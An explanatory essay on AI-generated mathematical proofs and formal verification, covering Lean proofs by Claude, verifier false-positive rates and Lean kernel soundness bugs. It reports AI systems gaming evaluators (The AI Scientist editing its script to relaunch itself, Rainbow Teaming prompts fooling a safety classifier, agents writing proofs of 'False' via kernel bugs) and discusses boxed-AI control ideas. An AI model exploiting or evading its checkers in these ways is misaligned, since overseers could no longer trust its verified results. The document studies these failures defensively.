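The agent also attempted 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties. Gemini wrote the formal statements. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that reviewers judged to be correctly stated and new.

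More recent AI systems have also failed on most hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems have solved 17 problems since August.

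### From a construction to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues combined program search with proof search on the finite field Kakeya problem, where the goal is to find the smallest set of points that contains a complete line in every direction.

In a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, so that a line leaving one side returns on the opposite side, the smallest set containing a line in every direction has seven points. The grid has four directions, each with three parallel lines of three points. Deleting any two points breaks at most two of the three lines in each direction, so the remaining seven points still contain a line in every direction. Deleting three points always breaks all three lines in some direction. Three points form only three pairs, and each pair shares a line in only one direction, so in at least one of the four directions the three points lie on three different lines.

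The general problem allows any prime p in place of 3, and more dimensions. AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction, but its evaluator could test it for only a limited number of primes. Georgiev and colleagues gave the construction's program to Deep Think, a Gemini system built for long chains of reasoning. Deep Think proved that the construction always works and gave an exact formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean.

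AlphaEvolve's tests covered only some cases, and Deep Think's argument might have contained a subtle mistake. The Lean proof removed both doubts, so the final result does not depend on any of the three systems being reliable.

A single agent can sometimes find both a new method and a proof that it works. Tsoukalas and colleagues let an agent change the schedule of step sizes in an optimisation algorithm. The agent found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster with it than earlier work had guaranteed.

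### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to close with help from Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier work. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year project to write a proof in Lean.

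In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude model took 11 days to finish the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Claude used about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean was the one-line statement of the goal.

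The proof follows Wiles's strategy. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce a certain elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve. The proof shows that this curve would have to correspond to a kind of modular form (a highly symmetrical function) that does not exist.

Claude's early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me stores a network of statements, each linked to the simpler statements its proof uses. An agent can prove a statement by assuming the simpler ones are true, while other agents work on those. The platform marks the final theorem as proved only when every statement it depends on has been proved.

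This arrangement also limited the damage from mistakes. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed the error, the agents could have wasted days on the lemma, but they could not have completed a proof that depended on it, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

The platform had checked each piece separately, so Anthropic's team built all of them as a single project. They confirmed that the proof contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also relies on. A separate tool compared the statement with a reference version and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. An independently written kernel called nanoda also accepted the proof.

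Checking a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes trying to compile the files and quickly running out of memory. Buzzard would not vouch for the result until the files compiled on a machine with 96 cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory, to which Anthropic provided temporary access. A clean build on such a machine takes just under six hours, which is far less than 11 days of work by dozens of agents but still beyond an ordinary laptop.

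The files are also hard to learn from. They have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word. Many of the famous results used in the proof appear only in special cases that are strong enough for Fermat's theorem. None of this affects the final result, but it makes the proof much less useful to mathematicians who want to build on it.

An even larger proof followed in November 2026, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it.

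### The invariant subspace problem

A new result can have a much shorter formal proof. In December 2026, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether transformations of a space always map some smaller part of it into itself. For example, doubling all horizontal distances in a plane and tripling all vertical ones maps each axis to itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finitely many dimensions, with complex numbers, every linear transformation maps some line into itself.

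In infinitely many dimensions this can fail. One example acts on infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. It moves every entry one place to the right and puts 0 in front. This transformation maps no line into itself, but it does map the set of all lists that begin with 0 into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of these lists, meaning one that never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, has such an invariant subspace. The subspace must be closed, which means it contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it, and it must be neither the whole space nor just the zero list. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace.

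The Lean version has 16 files and 3,753 lines. It is this short partly because Mathlib already defines the spaces and transformations it uses, while for Fermat's theorem Claude had to build much of the necessary theory first. Short files are easier for outsiders to check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the proof from its source files and running it through three separate kernels, all of which accepted it.

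The auditors also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the proof. Finally, they traced the statement back to Mathlib's definitions to confirm that it describes the space in the original problem. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, so a proof about those spaces would not have been new.

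## The argument that a trusted check makes creativity safe

Anyone who trusts Lean can accept Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without trusting Claude. The broader hope is that a trusted check can do the same for machine-made ideas of many other kinds. That hope rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The verifier accepts only candidates that meet its specification.
2. Every candidate that meets the specification is safe and useful enough for its intended use.
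3. The generator affects the world only through accepted candidates.
4. Selecting on the verdict does not steer the generator towards the verifier's mistakes.
5. The tasks people want done allow such a check.

If all five are true, the generator may be as inventive, and as little understood, as its users like.

Factoring 8,633 comes close to the ideal case because only one pair of factors greater than 1 passes the multiplication check. Even a generator built to mislead people could only give the right answer or fail. Most tasks have many acceptable solutions, and the generator determines which one people get. The specification therefore has to exclude the worst candidates, including kinds that no honest engineer would write. A program that sorts a customer list correctly might also send a copy to a stranger, and a specification that covers only the order of the output would allow this.

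Each premise excludes a different kind of failure:

- An unsound verifier accepts wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.
- An incomplete specification allows harmful solutions. Dharna and colleagues tell of a fusion reactor controller that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put dangerous strain on the machine.
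- A generator that can run code may cause trouble before anyone accepts its work. An automated research system called The AI Scientist edited its own experiment script to relaunch itself, and the script called itself endlessly until it crashed.
- Selection can favour candidates that fool the evaluator. Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, collected prompts that made its safety classifier mislabel safe responses.
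- Some tasks have no suitable check. No automatic procedure can determine this week whether a new drug will be safe after 20 years of use.

The premise about steering matters because most verifiers make some mistakes. If the verifier were perfect, the premise would be unnecessary, because there would be no mistakes to steer towards.

### Versions of the argument

The most cautious version lets almost no information out of the system. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that has to prove a formally stated theorem. Only a proof checker reads the proof. The checker outputs a single bit showing whether the proof is valid, and discards the proof. The post extends this to every problem in NP, with a certificate in place of the proof.

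Nothing hidden in the proof can mislead anyone, because nobody sees it. The AI can still fail to supply a proof, so a "no" does not show that the theorem is false. The bigger drawback is that the system isn't very useful, because mathematicians can't learn from a proof they never see, and the hard part of research is often working out which theorem to prove. An AI that suggested theorems would help more, but it would have far more influence over what people do next.

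In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) applies the argument to software. Developers would specify what a program must do, and a language model would write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The proof checker would catch anything the model hallucinated in the proof. Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If machines take over this work, many more tasks will allow this kind of check. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge would then be to write the right specification, but considers this progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

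Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a bolder claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), calling mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling very capable AI because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This holds for any sound proof system, but it supports only the first premise. For example, a proof that a robot never moves faster than walking pace does not show that the robot is safe around children.

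In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark proposed using neural networks to write formally verified code and running that code instead of letting the networks act directly. The success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny but 27% in Lean. Low success rates make this approach less useful but not less safe, since a failed attempt just leaves the developer without a program.

Dharna and colleagues argue for a weaker claim, that the tendency behind exploits can also speed up scientific discovery, provided that people channel it through well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement. This keeps people involved, whereas the five-premise argument would let the verifier decide alone. They also warn that an optimizer can learn to exploit a laboratory, a peer-review process or even a proof checker. In their view, protection comes from having several kinds of correction,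 such as replication, experiment and expert scrutiny.

They don't think better checks will be enough, either. They want AI systems that learn the intent of a task as well as its literal instructions, which would be unnecessary if the full argument worked. They also suspect that holding a search strictly to a fixed objective can prevent the most surprising discoveries, because the steps toward them often look unpromising. If so, even a perfect check could reduce the creativity it is supposed to make safe.

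### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose a verifier makes only rare mistakes. Whether people can rely on its verdict still depends on how often the generator is right. Let g be the share of candidates that are correct, s the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The correct share of accepted candidates is

sg / (sg + f(1 − g))

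Suppose one candidate in a million is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and one in every 10,000 wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts the correct one and about 100 wrong ones. Only about 1% of the accepted candidates are correct, even though the verifier classifies 99.99% of all candidates correctly.

If the generator were reliable enough that half its candidates were correct, only about one in 10,000 candidates accepted by the same verifier would be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to solutions that a verifier selects as training data, and also finds that a larger share of them are false positives when the generator is weaker.

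The generator's reliability drops out of the formula only when f is exactly zero. The argument then holds, because every accepted candidate is correct, however rare correct candidates are. An exact check matters most for creative work, where successes are often rare. Most of FunSearch's runs missed the record cap set, but this did not undermine the result because the check was exact. With the imperfect verifier in the example, f would have to fall to about one in 100 million before 99% of accepted candidates were correct.

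### Adding a second check

One way to reduce f is to require candidates to pass two verifiers. Suppose the second, like the first, accepts every correct candidate and 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, only 1 in 100 million wrong candidates passes both. Out of 100 million candidates, 100 are correct and about one wrong candidate is accepted, so the correct share of accepted candidates rises from 1% to 99%.

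If the two verifiers make the same mistakes, the share stays at 1%. If the second accepts half of the wrong candidates that passed the first, the share rises to only 2%. A second verifier is useful if it rejects wrong candidates that the first accepts, and its error rate over all candidates does not show whether it does.

Language models that serve as judges often make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar then compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such verdicts. The vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting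 reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra verdicts can therefore be worth paying for, but only a trial on the task in question will show whether they are.

Two proof checkers can also miss the same error. If the theorem statement doesn't express the intended claim, an independently written kernel will accept the proof just as Lean's does.

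### Trying until something passes

The generator can also keep producing candidates until the verifier accepts one. In the example with one verifier, about one candidate in 9,900 passes. The chance that at least one has passed is 64% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000. The accepted candidate still has only about a 1% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took.

In 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak language models could match strong ones by resampling, Stroebl and colleagues showed how this limit affects code. They had models write programs for two collections of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests showed which accepted programs were really correct. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, even a program that had passed the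 original tests was less likely to be correct than the first attempt of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

They also took mistakes into account, giving each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they compared, even with free computing. This is because easy tasks usually yield a correct program within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

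The models in this study are now old, but the limit comes from the verifier's false positives, so it applies to newer models too. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from this limit because they assume a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof.

Later research has made it harder to rely on small trials. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied verifiers that score each answer, so that users can raise the pass mark and draw more samples until one reaches it. They proved that results at a low pass mark do not determine results at a high one. Two verifiers can look identical at low pass marks, but as the mark rises, one can approach perfect accuracy while the other falls towards zero. At a very high pass mark, the result depends on the few wrong answers with the highest scores, which a small trial may miss entirely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling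 Hurts*, also warn that extra sampling can lead to a worse answer.

In an example from Iyengar, a small language model with enough attempts produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 mathematics problems. Choosing its most common answer gave the right result for only about 43%. A perfect verifier would have found the correct answers that this method missed.

Iyengar's data also show that f depends on the generator as well as the verifier. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong, because weaker models also write more wrong programs. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, and that the tests accept every correct program. Then about 3% of the stronger model's accepted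 programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weaker model's.

When the verifier gives a score, resetting the pass mark for each generator can stop a stronger generator's wrong answers from passing more often than a weaker one's. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. At a fixed pass mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar adjusted the mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, that number fell to nine. Tests that return only pass or fail have no mark to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator may need to write better tests.

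## When the checker itself is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a separately written checker both accepted a wrong proof, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Stroebl and colleagues had assumed that a proof checker never does this. Proof kernels are the best case for the premise that a verifier accepts only candidates that meet its specification, so the details of this failure matter for the whole argument.

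### What a Lean proof depends on

The kernel that checks a Lean proof is a program, so the proof's trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the runtime that manages its memory, the library it uses for very large whole numbers, and the hardware it runs on.

Lean's logic must also be trusted, because even a flawless kernel would accept falsehoods if the logic were inconsistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that offers some reassurance. Werner translated a relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that related logic would also produce a contradiction in the extended set theory.

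Programming mistakes are a more practical worry, and they can occur anywhere in the trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that older versions of GMP, the large-number library, can in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that had a similar effect.

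Lean's developers use the term "soundness bug" for a flaw that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One false statement is enough to prove any other statement. If the kernel accepted 0 = 1, for example, multiplying both sides by any number would prove that number equal to 0, so all numbers would be equal. Lean has a statement named `False` that should have no proof, and a basic rule of the logic derives any other statement from it. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to prove `False`.

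A soundness bug makes it possible to prove any statement, including false ones, but a proof that never uses the bug remains valid.

### The Collatz "disproof"

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. Extensive testing has found no exception.

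On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked with `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives this sequence of events in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

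The flaw was in how the kernel handles nested data type definitions, which use one type inside another, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. The conversion dropped any parameter that the data never used, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. A malformed expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

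Lean's ordinary front end does check these parameters. To avoid that check, a proof had to include a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura thought suggestions to restrict such programs were misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. He is right that the repair had to be in the kernel, because if the kernel relied on the front end to reject bad definitions, the front end would become part of the trusted base.

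The other checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check the parameters that Lean's kernel skipped. But Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name inside one kind of expression. Someone had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

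### What AI systems found when people asked them to look

Other searches support Breitner's explanation. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, look for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The model got more help with one system than the other, so the counts are not a fair comparison of their safety. A later search did not repeat Lean's clean result.

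Three days before Kumar published the Collatz proof, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which could be exploited only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding it. Afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from this period. Some fixed soundness bugs, while others were precautions.

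Selsam found more bugs in August with OpenAI's internal models. One came from a shortcut in which the kernel treated A and C as matching if it had already found that A matched B and B matched C. The kernel's matching test sometimes misses a match, so a direct comparison could give a different answer. The kernel's verdict therefore depended on which comparisons it had made earlier, and an OpenAI agent used this to write two different proofs of `False`. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs because it had the same bug.

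### Small kernels and outside checks

The oldest defence is to keep the kernel small, so there is less code to get wrong. Lawrence Paulson (2026), who helped to create the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean and Rocq have neglected this defence. He points out that some systems derive complicated data types and recursive functions from a few simple principles. The code that does this is outside the kernel, so mistakes in it cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles nested types itself, and that is where the Collatz bug was. Several of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from complicated features in its kernel. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light, or its verified version Candle, to anyone who cares most about soundness.

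Lean's developers rely more on checking the same proof in several ways. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to exploit the system. It recommends a tool called comparator for checking malicious proofs, and tells users to treat any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious.

To use comparator, someone writes a trusted file with the theorem statement and leaves the proof blank. The submitted proof goes in a second file. Comparator checks that the theorem statements in the two files match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then exports the proof and runs it through the kernel again, separately from the code that produced it. The configuration shown on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits three axioms and leaves nanoda off.

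Comparing the statements matters because a proof can mislead people even when the kernel has no bug. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign in a Lean file to mean multiplication and then proved that 1 + 0 = 0. The standard tools of the time flagged no problem.

Comparator did not protect against the Collatz bug, because it passes the exported proof to the same kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore told people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The public version of comparator now runs nanoda by default.

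The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs many checkers on the same collection of tests. It had 36 checkers by December 2026 (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). When someone finds a soundness bug, the developers can add the false proof to the collection to catch any checker that makes the same mistake. Lean Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* checks for the bug caused by the matching shortcut, and shows that the bug was in Lean 4.28.0, five numbered releases before the August version in which Selsam's search exposed it.

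### Why two checkers are not as safe as the numbers suggest

Even when two checkers' errors are independent, multiplying their error rates gives the chance that both accept a wrong proof only if the generator produces wrong proofs at random. If each checker accepts one wrong proof in 10,000, a generator working at random needs about 100 million attempts to get a wrong proof past both. A generator that can test proofs against each checker separately needs about 20,000 attempts to find a weakness in each, but it then has to combine the two weaknesses in one proof.

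Bugs in two checkers can be difficult to combine. If a proof contains two separate tricks, one for each checker, each checker will reject the trick meant for the other. The Collatz proof avoided this problem because Lean's kernel skipped an entire expression, so almost anything could go there, including an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Many pairs of bugs are not this easy to combine, so a second checker still makes an attack much harder.

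Some checkers also have the same bugs from the start. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for these data types was translated from the official kernel. Nanoda's code is separate, but it also had one of the August bugs. Adding a third or fourth checker helps most when its author has solved the difficult parts differently.

Paulson is sceptical of independent checkers in general, and as of 30 July knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional mistakes Selsam had found by then. This does not fully answer Paulson, because these cases were deliberate attacks, not false theorems that someone had believed. But it does show that nanoda would have stopped most of the known attacks on Lean's kernel.

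### Proving that a checker is correct

After the summer's bugs, Breitner decided that Lean needed a checker that had been proved correct. Claude wrote the checker, called con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory. Con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of `False`, as long as that set theory is consistent and the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. When Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

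This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If that kernel still has a bug, the correctness proof could be wrong. But people can now examine this one fixed proof with every checker they have, which is easier than worrying about a kernel bug in every new theorem.

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a partial solution. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in one compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both programs, although a mistake in the shared method still could.

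Lean users can now check their proofs with the official kernel and four others using a single command. Checking is still fast; con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib on eight processor threads. But De Moura warns that the current way of using outside checkers will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

### How much a kernel bug should worry people

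Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, considers two common reactions to AI-written proofs too simple. One is that a theorem must be true if it comes with Lean code. The other is that passing Lean's check means little, because Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug and AI systems exploit whatever is checking them.

The pessimists are right that search makes a bug in the checker more likely to be found. For years, people trying to prove theorems almost never ran into a soundness bug, but AI systems looking for such bugs found several within weeks. A search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts will also keep any false proof that gets past it. The danger is greatest for famous open problems, where real proofs are rare.

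It is less clear whether AI systems will look for bugs unprompted. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit Lean without explicit instructions. That is encouraging, but generators in other fields have exploited their evaluators without being told to, so it would be unwise to assume this will continue.

Optimists can point out that the bugs did little lasting harm. The Collatz proof stood for three days, and the repair took an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the three soundness bugs Selsam reported in August all needed deliberately constructed input, so they did not threaten people checking proofs they had written themselves. After each repair, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel, and those that did not use the bug will normally pass. Ordinary refereeing has no automatic recheck like this. Three of the papers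 OpenAI released in October have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

The Collatz repair may have been unusually fast, because a disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract suspicion. A false lemma in an obscure field could go unnoticed for much longer. The optimists still have the better case in mathematics, because a published proof can be checked again whenever a better kernel appears. Their case is weaker when people act on a verdict immediately. If a company had relied on Lean's July kernel to decide whether a program was safe to run, a repair three days later could not have undone what the program had already done.

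## What a verdict covers and what it leaves out

Even a sound verifier accepts both an excellent program and a dangerous one if both meet the specification, and its verdict does not distinguish between them. The case for trusted checks therefore depends on its second premise, that every candidate that passes is safe and useful enough.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input fixes this, and then only one output is possible for each input. But the program could still take a year to sort ten numbers, because neither requirement limits its running time.

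### A compression library with a proof

Early in 2026, Claude converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, from the programming language C into Lean. Kim Morrison, who works for the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the project, called lean-zip. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it through zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it, with little human guidance. CC's *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 sessions over two months.

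The main theorem covers any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and every compression level. If you compress the data and then decompress the result, you get back exactly what you started with:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

De Moura attributes the size limit to the way Claude built the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) show that by June the theorem worked for any limit the user chose.

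The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, the equation would still hold. Lean-zip comes close to this at level 0, where it stores the data without compressing it. In the zlib format, 1,000 bytes stored this way take up 1,011, because the format adds a header, a block marker and a checksum. The proof in *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide that uses lean-zip's theorem names, handles each level separately and includes level 0.

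No lossless compressor can meet a requirement that its output always be shorter than its input. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so a compressor that shortened them all would have to give two of them the same output, and no decompressor could determine which one to restore. A good compressor shortens the kinds of files people have and makes some others slightly longer. How well it does this depends on what those files are like, so people measure it with benchmarks.

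The round-trip theorem also does not specify the file format. A compressor that flips every bit and a decompressor that flips them back would satisfy it, although no other software could read the files. The same could happen if a library's compressor and decompressor were based on the same misreading of the published standard.

Further theorems in lean-zip help with this. De Moura reports that Claude also proved round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method gzip uses. The proof guide includes theorems about the exact bits the encoder produces, and others showing that the decoder ignores anything after the end of the data and that faster loops give the same results as simpler ones. None of the guide's theorems limits the size of the output.

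A theorem about the exact bits is useful only if the Lean description of the format matches the standard, which is written in English. Senjak (2018), who had earlier verified DEFLATE in Coq (now Rocq), pointed out that such a formal description cannot be verified. Senjak instead tested the Coq description on a standard collection of files. For lean-zip, zlib's own tests serve the same purpose.

### What 105 million test runs found

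The round-trip theorem covers the decompressor only when it reads data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. Attackers send other kinds of data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip with a Claude agent. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from the agent's copy so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent then used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

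It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. Sums in 64-bit arithmetic wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write past the end of the reserved memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean released up to then.

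The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about. The code did not check the size listed for a file's contents, so a tiny file with a listed size of billions of gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The runtime is part of the trusted base, so that fault belongs with the kernel bugs. The crash is a clearer case of a missing specification. The round-trip theorem can't explain the clean result in the verified code, because most of the inputs did not come from lean-zip's compressor. The result is probably due in large part to Lean as a programming language, which normally requires either a proof or a check while the program runs that it never reads past the end of an array. The C library, zlib, has no such protection, and its home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists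 a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers, the programs that translate C into machine code. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to write random C programs and found bugs in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, most of which had been proved correct. CompCert produced wrong code in six cases, once by evaluating −1 ≤ 1 as false. All six errors came from the unverified part that prepares a program for the verified stages.

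Two more CompCert bugs came from the specification, whose formal description of the processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a certain number in an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that fit the description but were impossible on the real chip. The next program in the chain happened to reject them, so they did no harm. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no optimisation bugs of the kind they had found in all the other compilers. Proof worked very well for the code and properties it covered.

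### Does the theorem match the claim?

Mathematicians face the same problem when they read a formal theorem. On Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but it has no valid proof because it is false.

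When a mistake makes a theorem's statement too strong, the author often notices because the proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous because it only makes the proof easier. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero by requiring 0 < a, but types a < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem applies to nothing and is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof a line or two long. If an AI system writes both the statements and the proofs, and keeps whatever it proves, it will tend to collect weak statements.

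A formal theorem can also be correct and still differ from the one in the paper. About 290 of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main results. But a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. Buzzard has no particular reason to doubt the other papers, but in November nobody had yet checked systematically whether their Lean statements matched the theorems in the text.

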